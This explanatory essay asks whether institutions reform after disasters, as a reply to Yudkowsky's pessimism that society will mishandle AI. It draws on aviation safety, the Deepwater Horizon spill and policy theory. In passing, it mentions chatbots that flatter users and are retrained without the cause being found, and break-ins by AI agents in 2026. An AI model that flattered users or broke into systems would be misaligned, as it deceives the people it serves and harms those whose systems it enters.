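# Do institutions learn from disaster? Crisis-driven reform as a reply to pessimism about society's handling of AI

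## What is inadequacy pessimism, and what is the reply from institutional learning?

Inadequacy pessimism is the view that society reliably fails to act well on serious known problems, and will therefore fail on artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents expect governments, companies and experts to mishandle dangerous AI even when the danger is public and somebody knows roughly what to do. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

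A common reply appeals to institutional learning, which is a lasting change in an organisation's or government's rules and practice caused by evidence of failure. Regulators rewrote the rules for airlines after crashes and for banks after collapses. States have limited their nuclear arsenals and phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. If institutions can improve like this, the poor state of AI policy in any given year is weak evidence about the eventual outcome. Both sides can agree on nearly every fact about present incompetence, but they disagree about whether it will last.

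### Why known problems persist

Yudkowsky set out the general theory in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). MIRI introduced the book in *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017) with a passage from the preface, where Yudkowsky offers a way to guess "where society will or won't be effective" in pursuing widely shared goals. He starts from the efficient market, in which an outsider cannot predict which way a share price will move because thousands of traders have already acted on anything the outsider might notice. He then asks whether medicine, science and government work in a similar way, so that if there were a cheap and obvious way to save ten thousand lives, somebody would already be using it. He calls a part of society adequate if the answer is yes, and inadequate if good evidence shows the chance going unused.

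The book uses a simple model of academic research to explain why an inadequate system can be very hard to repair. Researchers take up any project that yields enough citations for the work, and grantmakers fund any project that yields enough prestige for the money. A project that would save many lives cheaply but bring few citations and little prestige is therefore neither funded nor carried out. A single altruistic researcher can't get a grant for it, and a single altruistic grantmaker can't find a qualified researcher to do it. If only one of the two groups were pursuing the wrong goal, a single altruist in that group could get the project done.

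Yudkowsky gives three causes, none of which requires anyone to be stupid or wicked. Sometimes the people who decide would gain nothing, or would lose, by doing what others need. Sometimes they cannot tell whose information to trust, since hundreds of people are trying to persuade them. And sometimes a whole system is in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone, although everybody would do better if all changed together.

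The book's main example concerns newborn babies who need intravenous feeding because their digestive tracts do not work. For decades American hospitals used a fluid whose fat came from soybean oil, and many of the babies developed liver disease. In one comparison that Yudkowsky cites, 12 of 49 babies on soybean oil died, against 3 of 42 on a fish oil formula. Yet a doctor who gave an unapproved formula risked being fired, the hospital risked a lawsuit, and a scientist who proposed a large, definitive trial was unlikely to get funding.

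The psychiatrist Scott Alexander later revisited the case in Astral Codex Ten's *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, relying on a speech by Kathleen Gura, the Boston Children's Hospital pharmacist who did most to win approval for the formula. Gura's team wrote almost 20 grant proposals, and the funders always answered that everyone knew the fat was not the problem. The manufacturer, Fresenius, saw no business case for applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because the disease was rare and the fluid cheap. The FDA acted fairly well in this account. Its staff allowed the first emergency import within 48 hours and later found money for a small trial. Doctors who had seen that trial's result would not put babies in a control group, which hindered a larger trial.

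All this fits Yudkowsky's theory better than a story of one bad agency would. But his book came out before the FDA approved the formula in July 2018, 14 years after the first baby with liver disease recovered on it, as Alexander records in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Drum on the Fish Oil Story*. He estimates that hundreds to thousands of babies died preventable deaths in the meantime. The system had been stuck, but it changed after a small group had pushed at it for more than a decade.

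Another of the book's main examples has held up less well. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's real output had been on a falling trend, then grew by 2.3 percent immediately after the Bank of Japan began creating far more money in 2013. He took this as proof that bloggers had understood the economy better than the bank. Matthew Barnett, in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023), checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling, apart from during the Great Recession. He could find no clear change in the trend after 2013. Barnett does not argue that the bank was wrong to create the money, but Yudkowsky's error weakens the idea that an outsider can confidently spot an institution's failure, and inadequacy pessimism depends on many such judgements. Yudkowsky himself warns that it is easy to invent an argument for the inadequacy of almost anything.

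### A separate ground for pessimism about AI

Misalignment, meaning an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend, is a technical problem, and researchers disagree about how hard it is. Inadequacy pessimism is instead doubt about whether companies and governments would use a solution if researchers found one. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have an 80 percent chance of finding a method that works, and that companies and governments have a 25 percent chance of adopting it properly once it exists. The chance that both happen is 20 percent. Perfect institutions would raise that figure to 80 percent, while a perfect research programme would raise it only to 25 percent. Someone can therefore be optimistic about the research and still expect a bad outcome.

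The causes in the book apply fairly easily to AI. A company that holds back a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) for another six months of testing bears the cost of the delay, while everyone benefits, including its rivals. Officials hear from experts who contradict one another and have no easy way to rank them. Companies that would all prefer a slower race still have reason not to slow down alone.

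The technical and institutional worries reinforce each other, because a harder problem demands more of institutions. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that if humanity gets superhuman AI wrong on the first try, nobody survives to learn from the mistake. He also expects institutions to learn little from the smaller failures that come before it, and his reason is a general rule about institutions that would apply just as well to banks or hospitals.

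### The Law of Continued Failure

The rule appears near the end of Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay on why people put off work on AI safety. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match humans across most kinds of thinking.) Yudkowsky describes a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but 10 percent of the time when seated with two actors who feigned apathy. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm works less as evidence of fire than as permission to act, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argues that signs of approaching AGI will always be open to dispute, so no event will ever give that permission.

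Yudkowsky doubts that even a severe shock would make a failing society reform. His law of continued failure is that a society competent enough to correct itself after a disaster would not have made the original mistake. His example, based on the American Social Security number, is a country that uses a nine-digit number, in plain text, as the password for everybody's bank accounts and credit applications. A country careless enough to do that, he reasons, will not fix the problem after a hundred million of the numbers leak. He makes an exception for systems that already do most of the important things right and fail in only one or two steps.

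Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used the exception to contrast AI with spaceflight in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. NASA had been close to a working spacecraft, so its engineers could learn from a single failure. When a chatbot misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, its developers cannot trace the cause to a specific fault, and they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

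The law's weak point is its exception for institutions that were nearly competent before their disaster. If the evidence that NASA was nearly competent before Apollo 1 is that it recovered afterward, then no recovery could count against the law. A fair test needs a separate measure of how well an institution worked before its disaster.

The law also fits poorly with *Inadequate Equilibria*. The law treats competence as a trait that a society has or lacks, whereas the book traces failure to incentives. Incentives can change for many people at once when a disaster brings lawsuits, new statutes or public anger. Sometimes a change in payment is enough. Infections from central lines, tubes that run into a large vein, were killing about 60,000 American patients a year by the book's figures. A five-item checklist that included hand-washing could cut the infections by half or more, but hospitals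 neglected it for years. Then more hospitals adopted such precautions, probably in part because the Affordable Care Act had tied federal payments to infection rates, and infections fell by 43 percent nationwide without hospital staff becoming more intelligent.

### The reply, step by step

In everyday form the reply is hardly an argument at all. *Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins from its author's old assumption about AI that "we'd figure it out. We always do", with politicians waking up after some early scare. The author has since come to doubt it. Set out in steps, the reasoning is this:

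1. Institutions that failed badly have afterwards reformed. The evidence usually offered is aviation safety, bank regulation after 2008 and the international bodies that states built after the world wars. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and the later loosening of some banking rules, tell against it.
2. The reforms followed from feedback. Arms control after nuclear near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) is a test of this, and so is the ozone treaty, which governments signed before mass harm. Both cases, along with safety exercises and demonstrations, also bear on whether the feedback has to be a disaster.
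3. AI will give feedback of this sort, clearly enough and early enough for people to act on it. Here the evidence is the record of AI harms since 2016, the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, and the speed of AI progress.
4. So the present incompetence of institutions does not settle the outcome.

Someone can accept this conclusion and still expect catastrophe, because it undermines only the inference that institutions will fail when it counts because they are failing now. Some critics of the pessimists go further. Barnett, for example, forecast in 2023 that governments would adopt stricter AI rules as the systems grew more capable.

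Anyone who accepts the Law of Continued Failure must deny that badly failing institutions reform, or explain away the apparent cases. A pessimist can instead accept the historical cases of reform and argue that AI will not give usable feedback in time. This position is easier to defend because success stories from aviation, however many, would not refute it.

It is hard to show that feedback from a disaster caused a reform. A focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda, may only speed up a law that officials had drafted years before. People also remember the disasters that led to reform, and a fair count would include those that did not. Yudkowsky and Soares offer COVID-19 as an example of a disaster that did not lead to reform. Scientists could not rule out that a laboratory leak had started the pandemic, yet as of August 2025 gain-of-function research,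 which can make viruses more lethal or more infectious, continued largely unrestricted around the world.

### What counts as learning

An institution has no mind of its own, so its learning has to show up in rules and practice and outlast the people who saw the failure. If officials weaken a reform once the memory of the crisis fades (a rollback), the institution learned only temporarily at best.

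The full sequence, or learning cycle, runs from failure through detection, diagnosis, a new rule and enforcement to a check on results, and it can break at any step. In anaesthesia, which Yudkowsky discusses drawing on the legal scholars David Hyman and Charles Silver, it broke at diagnosis and later resumed. By the 1950s, between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients who went under anaesthetic died, and the rate then stayed level for more than two decades, although researchers knew of the deaths and studied them extensively. Hyman and Silver think that anaesthetists had come to regard each death as a tragedy that nobody could have prevented. In 1978 an article recast the deaths as a problem of human factors, meaning how equipment and routines lead people into mistakes. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists issued standards of practice, and the threat of lawsuits gave its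 members a strong reason to follow them. By Hyman and Silver's figures, mortality fell to less than a hundredth of its old level.

Institutions can also react very strongly to a disaster without learning from it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States toppled the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as a case where a shock gave some officials an excuse to do what they already wanted to do. The policy did not come from a diagnosis of how the attacks had succeeded.

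Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, American organisational theorists, drew a finer distinction in *Organizational Learning* (1978). In single-loop learning, people in an organisation find and correct an error without changing the organisation's aims and assumptions. A thermostat works this way: it turns on the heat when the room gets cold, but cannot check whether the setting is sensible. In double-loop learning, people also revise the norms, policies or objectives behind the error. Single-loop learning is often enough, as when a mechanic replaces a cracked part. But it was of little use to anaesthetists while they believed that a certain number of deaths was unavoidable.

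The same distinction applies to AI companies. A developer that retrains a chatbot after complaints that it flatters users has corrected an error without revising the assumptions that led to it. To revise them, the developer would have to ask whether it should release a model at all when no one can explain why the model behaves as it does.

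## How does a crisis lead to reform?

A disaster changes the law through politics. Typically, an event does visible harm and draws attention, and people in government settle on a cause. Someone proposes a solution that already exists in draft, and a legislature or agency adopts it. Officials then start enforcing the new rule while the public loses interest. This sequence resembles the learning cycle, but it can produce a new law without a sound diagnosis, because lawmakers need only a cause that enough of them agree on.

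### Streams and windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in 1984. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces it to a 1972 model in which problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon likewise described three separate streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to think need action, because of complaints about existing programmes or a major event. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups draft proposals and revise them for years. The politics stream consists of the public mood, election results and pressure from organised interests. When the three streams meet, a policy window opens, which is a short period when a reform that opponents had blocked can pass.

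On this view, a crisis usually gives an opening to people who already have a solution, rather than producing a new one. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had leased in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers, and an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. That October the US government ordered offshore operators to draw up plans for finding and reducing hazards. In *Reform in Real Time*, a study of the American response, Christopher Carrigan traces this rule to talks between the regulator and the oil industry's trade association in the early 1990s. The plans were already the industry's own recommended practice, and the regulator had started work on a rule in 2006, but it took the spill to make them compulsory.

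Kingdon applied the term "focusing event" even to an official's personal experience. Thomas Birkland (2018), a political scientist at North Carolina State University, argues that this was too broad. Under the narrower definition he had offered in 1997, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls mainly on one place or group of people. The public learns of it at about the same time as officials do, so no agency or company has a head start in explaining it away. The deaths of the babies fed on soybean oil don't fit this definition, since they came one at a time in separate hospitals.

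An accident surprises people more if they thought it unlikely. Jonathan Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, a talk on how crises change regulation, suggested that an accident may cause more scandal in a safer society. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, drilling in American federal waters had spilled only about 121,000 barrels of oil in the 35 years to 2009. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "today generally don't cause spills".

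### How long attention lasts

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle with five stages. At first experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. A crisis then alarms the public and makes people eager to solve the problem quickly. Next they realise what a solution would cost, and their interest gradually declines. For a long time afterwards, the issue gets only occasional attention. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood tested the idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) and found that governments made the most organisational changes when public concern was at its peak or immediately afterwards.

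The Gulf spill went through the cycle in about a year. Carrigan counted 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* in March 2010, and more than 200 in May. By August, coverage was approaching its old level. In Gallup's March 2010 poll, Americans who ranked economic growth above environmental protection outnumbered those who ranked the environment first by 15 percentage points. Opinion shifted towards the environment in May, but by March 2011 growth led by 18 points. From 1996 to 2009, Congress held one hearing with substantial discussion of regulating oil and gas operations. It held 13 in 2010, 7 in 2011 and 3 in 2012.

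Reform takes far longer than this. Edward Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, estimated that it often takes a decade or more, because causes are hard to establish and policies are hard to write and carry out. This delay favours proposals that are ready when the opportunity for reform arises, and it leaves enforcement to officials when few people are still watching them. After the Gulf spill, officials continued their work, issuing a final drilling safety rule in 2012 and stricter workplace safety rules in 2013. But the administration had also returned to promoting drilling, and in June 2012 it announced a programme that opened most of the known offshore reserves to leasing.

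### Which disasters changed policy

In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland compared the September 11 attacks, aviation security, earthquakes and hurricanes. He looked for changes in how people understood the problem and in political alliances, as well as in laws and regulations, and did not count a new law alone as evidence of learning. For earthquakes and hurricanes, he also examined *New York Times* stories from 1990 to 2002 to see whether they went beyond magnitude or wind speed to discuss engineering, science and policy. According to the publisher's summary, he examined several conditions for change: media attention, an issue that matters to much of the public, organised advocates, and existing policy ideas.

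Natural hazards met these conditions poorly. Experts agreed that the cheapest way to limit damage was to act beforehand, with better building codes and limits on building in flood plains. Birkland cites a 2005 estimate that each dollar spent on such measures yields four dollars in benefits. Yet the main federal programme, which Congress created in 1988, released money for prevention only after a disaster had struck. From 1988 to mid-1996 it spent less than 2 percent of what the government spent on general disaster relief. States had to write plans to qualify, but many plans were formalities with little connection to the projects that followed. After the Midwest floods of 1993, Congress raised the share of relief money that could go to prevention from 10 to 15 percent, but still released it only after disasters.

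Congress finally set up a fund for prevention before disasters in 2000, though the sums were small. Birkland concluded that the idea of prevention had entered the law without changing how officials behaved. Politicians get quick, visible credit for relief after a flood, but little for reducing the damage beforehand. Engineers and social scientists supported prevention, but no popular movement did.

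Aviation security received much more public attention and still went wrong. In December 1988, a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. A presidential commission criticised American airport security, and Congress passed a security law in 1990. In July 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing 230. Many officials suspected another bomb, and President Clinton appointed a commission led by Vice President Al Gore, which called for better screening of passengers and luggage. Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to certify the private companies that airlines hired to run the checkpoints.

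The agency had still not put that rule into force on 11 September 2001, when hijackers passed through checkpoints that such companies staffed. Airlines paid for the screening, so they had a strong incentive to hire the cheapest contractor. Two months after the attacks, Congress created a federal agency to take over the screening.

Delay was only part of the problem. Reformers had concentrated on bombs, and the rules then allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches. Certifying screeners promptly might have made them more careful, but they could still have let such knives through. Investigators had meanwhile concluded that the TWA 800 crash, which had given fresh momentum to security measures, was an accident, probably caused by fuel vapour igniting in a tank. The inquiry into the crash was part of a different and more successful system of accident investigation.

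### Oil spills, reactors and banks

A group based at Duke University collected ten case studies from offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in *Policy Shock* (2017). The editors, Balleisen, Wiener, Lori Bennear and Kimberly Krawiec, asked how regulation changes after a crisis, so they chose cases where some change had usually followed. The book therefore can't show how often disasters lead to reform, as Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*. They suggest American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps brought no significant regulatory change, and name the Acid Rain Program of 1990 as a reform that came without a crisis.

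Their cases show a wide range of responses, from gestures that hid inaction to tighter standards and new regulators. Carrigan (2012) had already noted in *Structured to Fail?* that policymakers overhauled the regulators after the 2008 financial crisis, the Gulf spill and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear meltdowns, each time to give the regulator a sharper focus. In other respects, countries reacted very differently to the same event, and much depended on their politics at the time. After Fukushima, the German government decided to close all its reactors, while France went on getting most of its electricity from nuclear power.

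Balleisen also listed what separates significant change from cosmetic change. Reform tends to go deeper when officials have already worked on proposals that stalled, when the harm is severe, and when the story has clear victims and villains. People must also feel that the same thing could happen to them, perhaps because they live nearby or depend on the same technology. Repeated crises add pressure and give experts a chance to refine their ideas. Most of these factors determine how strongly a government reacts but have little bearing on whether it has found the right cause.

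### How reform goes wrong

**Symbolic change.** A month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, US Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service, which leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected royalties and regulated safety. After the spill, critics argued that an agency with a stake in production could not regulate it strictly. Britain and Norway had already separated these functions. But Carrigan found that this complaint was largely absent from debate about the agency before the spill. Congress had been concerned with uncollected royalties, and none of the earlier bills to restructure the agency proposed splitting it up.

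The break-up changed little in practice. The royalty staff already worked separately, in Colorado. The new leasing and safety bureaus shared an office in New Orleans and a computer system, and a taskforce identified at least 49 points where one bureau's work depended on the other's. The government had created the old agency in 1982 after an earlier royalty scandal, partly because Congress thought dividing offshore work between agencies caused neglect and turf wars.

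Carrigan sees some merit in a symbolic reform of this kind because it satisfied the demand for action without tying policy to a public mood that soon passed, and it left room for the royalty reforms that Congress had been considering. This defence assumes that people's views in quiet times are their true preferences. But before the spill, those views were shaped a good deal by decades without a major offshore blowout in American waters, which is poor evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

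Reform sometimes comes before a disaster has been fully investigated. Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013) gives the example of the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks without seriously analyzing them. The Department of Homeland Security was created two days before the commission that would investigate the attacks. The new department absorbed the federal disaster agency, FEMA, and Birkland argues that this weakened FEMA's work on natural hazards. In 2005, after this reorganization, the government responded badly to Hurricane Katrina.

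Investigations of a disaster can blame the wrong cause, because investigators may have reason to protect themselves or their superiors. Birkland describes the White House report on Katrina as the sort that states the obvious or hides what officials did wrong. Others blamed the death toll on poor people's decisions to live below sea level, which drew attention away from those in charge. Birkland calls reports written mainly for effect "fantasy learning documents".

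Interested groups often attach a cause they already favoured to a new event, as the Bush administration did with Iraq after September 11. Mass shootings in the United States revive arguments about popular culture, and engineers who study a disaster tend to recommend more spending on infrastructure. But old proposals aren't necessarily bad. If Kingdon is right, they make up most crisis legislation, and the offshore safety plans of 2010 were old proposals too. The danger comes when nobody checks whether the proposal would have prevented the disaster.

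Sometimes investigators find the cause of a disaster, but cost, political opposition or bureaucratic delay stops the remedy. Birkland puts some aviation safety investigations in this group.

### When reform reaches the real cause

Birkland's example of genuine learning is NASA's response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. An investigation board found that foam breaking off the external fuel tank had damaged the shuttle's wing. NASA then required much closer inspection of heat shields and took steps to prevent further damage from foam. The board had a specific, physical cause to find, and NASA could apply the remedy itself. Investigators seldom have either advantage after a financial panic or a terrorist attack, so it matters more that they finish their work before lawmakers commit to a response.

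One way to gain time is to appoint investigators before a crisis. Wiener calls this "preparing to learn" from a crisis, as distinct from preparing to manage one, and *Policy Shock* favours standing expert bodies for the purpose. The Netherlands has had one since 2005. The Institute for Government's *The Dutch Safety Board* describes it as an independent body that can open investigations in many sectors and concentrates on lessons instead of blame.

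In *Role of Independent Investigatory Agencies in Crises*, Lori Bennear (2014) argued from the troubles of the US Chemical Safety Board that an investigatory agency needs competent leadership and good working relations with the industry and its regulators, as well as independence. A congressional committee reported in 2014 that the chairman's style had driven away all the board's experienced investigators, leaving it effectively unable to issue recommendations.

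The remedy also needs legal protection and defenders to survive once the public stops paying attention. In 1997 FEMA started Project Impact, which helped towns prepare for earthquakes and floods. When an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, in February 2001, supporters credited the programme with the light damage in Seattle. The Bush administration ended it that year, calling it ineffective. FEMA's director had created Project Impact without a mandate from Congress, and few local officials spoke up to save it.

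## How did aviation become so safe?

A passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight has about halved in every decade since the late 1960s. Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses this risk to measure air safety. MIT News' *Study*, an article on a 2024 paper by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, lists the worldwide figures, which include deaths from deliberate attacks.

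| Period | Boardings for each passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Flying has become much safer in some countries than in others. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by safety record. From 2018 to 2022, the risk of death in the top group, which includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, was about one in 80 million boardings. The risk was about the same in a middle group that includes Brazil, India and Turkey. In the rest of the world it was 36.5 times as high as in the top group.

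One year's death toll is a poor measure of safety, because a few crashes account for most deaths. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* shows one death on American airlines in 1980 and 526 in 1985. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 394 deaths on board in eight fatal accidents in 2025, against a five-year average of 198. An Air India crash and a collision near Washington accounted for more than three-quarters of the 2025 deaths. Even so, airlines had one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. IATA's rate for all accidents, including those that only damage the aircraft, has hardly changed, at 1.27 per million flights over the past five years and 1.31 over the past ten. Inflation may hide some progress, because IATA's threshold for serious damage, which is at most $1 million,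 has not risen since 2005.

Airlines already did most things right in the 1970s, when a passenger had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying on a trip. Yudkowsky's law of continued failure exempts nearly competent systems, and he could count airlines among them. Aviation is therefore weak evidence that a badly failing institution can recover, though it is much better evidence about how a fairly competent one keeps learning.

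### Finding the cause

Airliners carry flight recorders, which store instrument readings and cockpit sound in a casing that can survive a crash. Investigators can often use them to reconstruct a flight's last minutes even if everybody on board died.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for using this evidence. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. The current edition, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), requires the country where an aircraft crashes to open an investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. The lead investigator controls the wreckage and recorders, and must have the recorders read without delay.

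Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion "blame or liability". Courts can still punish people or award damages, but only in separate proceedings. Governments may not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. The restriction exists because pilots and mechanics who expect a prosecutor to read their statements have good reason to say less, and investigators then lose the account of what people saw and why they acted as they did.

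Governments took decades to arrive at these rules. The first edition of ICAO's *Annex 13* dates from 1951, according to the table of amendments in the 2010 edition. ICAO's council added rules on the purpose of an investigation and the use of flight recorders in 1975. In 1994 it added rules separating investigations from court proceedings and rules for investigating serious incidents, which are near misses with a high probability of an accident. "The difference between an accident and a serious incident lies only in the result", according to a note in the 2010 edition. The council added provisions on voluntary reporting without punishment in 2001 and a time limit for acting on recommendations in 2010.

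The investigating authority must also be independent of the aviation regulator. In the United States, Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation. A 1974 law separated the two, according to NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. An older NTSB page quotes Congress's reasoning that an investigating agency must be "totally separate and independent" from any other. The department also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules, approves aircraft designs and employs the air traffic controllers, so the FAA's own decisions may be among the causes of a crash.

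Many countries fall short of these rules. IATA examined investigations of accidents from 2019 to 2023 and found that governments had completed only 63 percent of the reports as the Convention requires. The share was 19 percent in Africa, which also has the highest accident rate. But countries of the former Soviet Union completed the highest share, 81 percent, and their accident rate in 2025 was still about twice the world average, so a report does little good unless an airline or regulator acts on it.

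### Making the regulator answer

The NTSB can recommend safety changes but can't order them. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the Secretary of Transportation must reply to each recommendation in writing within 90 days, and must accept it, accept part of it or refuse it. The secretary must give a timetable for carrying out whatever is accepted and reasons for any refusal. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the reply. Each year the secretary must also report to Congress on unfinished recommendations about airlines and explain any missed deadlines. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the reply deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

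Similarly, in Britain, anyone who receives a recommendation from the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) must respond within 90 days but need not comply (AAIB, *What is a Safety Recommendation*). Investigators can therefore recommend whatever they think would prevent the next accident and leave the regulator to weigh the cost. The regulator can refuse, but it must do so publicly, so journalists and bereaved families can find the refusal if the same kind of accident happens again.

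By 2017 the NTSB had made more than 14,500 recommendations across all kinds of transport, and recipients had acted favourably on over 80 percent, according to ISHN's *New NTSB video highlights transportation safety advances*. That figure counts a minor change to a manual the same as the redesign of an aircraft, and it doesn't show delays. Defense Daily's *To make an intractable problem go away* reports that the NTSB downgraded the FAA's progress on fuel tank explosions, icing and runway safety from acceptable to unacceptable. The FAA did not issue its main rule on making fuel tank vapour less flammable until 2008, 12 years after the loss of TWA 800.

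Investigators can also find safety problems through incidents that don't end in a crash. The AAIB's *30 years of investigating serious incidents* describes one on an Airbus A340 that received little press coverage. The investigation's six recommendations led Airbus to redesign the fuel systems of the A340 and the larger A380, and led regulators to require an independent low-fuel warning on large aircraft.

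### The warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, and its pilots could not see the ground. They misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. Their Boeing 727 hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, records that the crash prompted calls for terrain warning systems and for confidential reporting.

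The NTSB found that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that there was no system for passing such a warning to other companies. People had detected and understood the failure, but the learning cycle still failed because the lesson did not reach the pilots who needed it.

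The FAA responded in 1975 with a programme to collect reports of such events, and soon asked NASA to run it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began work on 15 April 1976. Anyone involved in aviation can send it a report. Analysts with experience in aviation read the reports, remove anything that could identify the sender, and put the most useful ones in a public database. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. It sent 36 alerts in February 2026, 13 of them about airports. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of extracts from the reports, so that pilots can read about mistakes they might make themselves.

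FAA regulations forbid the agency to use these reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes, which fall outside the scheme. The sender also gets some protection if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
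- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

NASA returns a date-stamped strip from the form, which pilots can use as proof of when they reported. A pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace therefore has a selfish reason to report the mistake promptly.

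NASA holds the reports because, unlike the FAA, it can't punish people. If the FAA held them, a promise of leniency would depend on the good faith of whoever was in charge that year. With NASA holding them, the FAA does not receive the sender's name. NASA also did not write the rules or run the control towers that a report might criticise.

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has received over 2.3 million. The reports are useful for finding out that a hazard exists and how people fall into it. According to NASA, they contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. The number of reports can't show how often a given error occurs, because pilots choose whether to report and the offer of immunity encourages some kinds of report more than others.

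### Two lessons that became routine

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. One of the captains, a senior KLM pilot, had begun his take-off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft had left the runway, but the captain dismissed the doubt and carried on. The following year a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was busy with a landing gear problem.

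Both crews had information that could have saved the flight. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and airlines developed what became known as crew resource management. It trains captains to ask for other people's views and junior crew members to speak up, and to persist if the captain ignores them. United began a full programme in 1981, and the FAA later made the training compulsory for airlines. NASA says its reporting system was also important in the method's early development.

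The effect of crew training on accidents is hard to isolate. According to an FAA manual on decision-making for crews, trial versions of its training reduced pilots' errors in tests by about 10 to 50 percent. Test errors are only a rough guide to crashes, though, and the NTSB still listed the adequacy of crew resource management training as a safety issue in a later study of crew errors.

The second lesson concerned equipment. On 31 August 1986 a small private plane flew into restricted airspace near Los Angeles and hit an Aeroméxico airliner above the suburb of Cerritos. The collision killed 82 people, 15 of them on the ground. Engineers had been working on collision-avoidance equipment since the 1950s, and in 1981 the FAA had chosen a design, now known as TCAS. The device sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, estimates from the replies whether any of them is on a collision course with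 its own, and if so tells the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry it, the two devices coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

In 1987 Congress required the equipment on larger airliners, and after an extension the airlines had until the end of 1993 to install it. This is close to what Kingdon would predict, since the crash led to a law mandating a device that specialists had already designed. The device also addressed the cause of the crash, because the pilots over Cerritos had apparently not seen each other in time.

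### The 80 percent target

Thirteen major accidents on American airlines killed 841 people between July 1994 and January 1997. In February 1997 the Gore commission, whose proposals on airport screening stalled, also called for an 80 percent cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. Traffic was growing, and the GAO, Congress's audit office, later estimated that fatal airline accidents could rise to nine a year by 2007 if the rate stayed the same.

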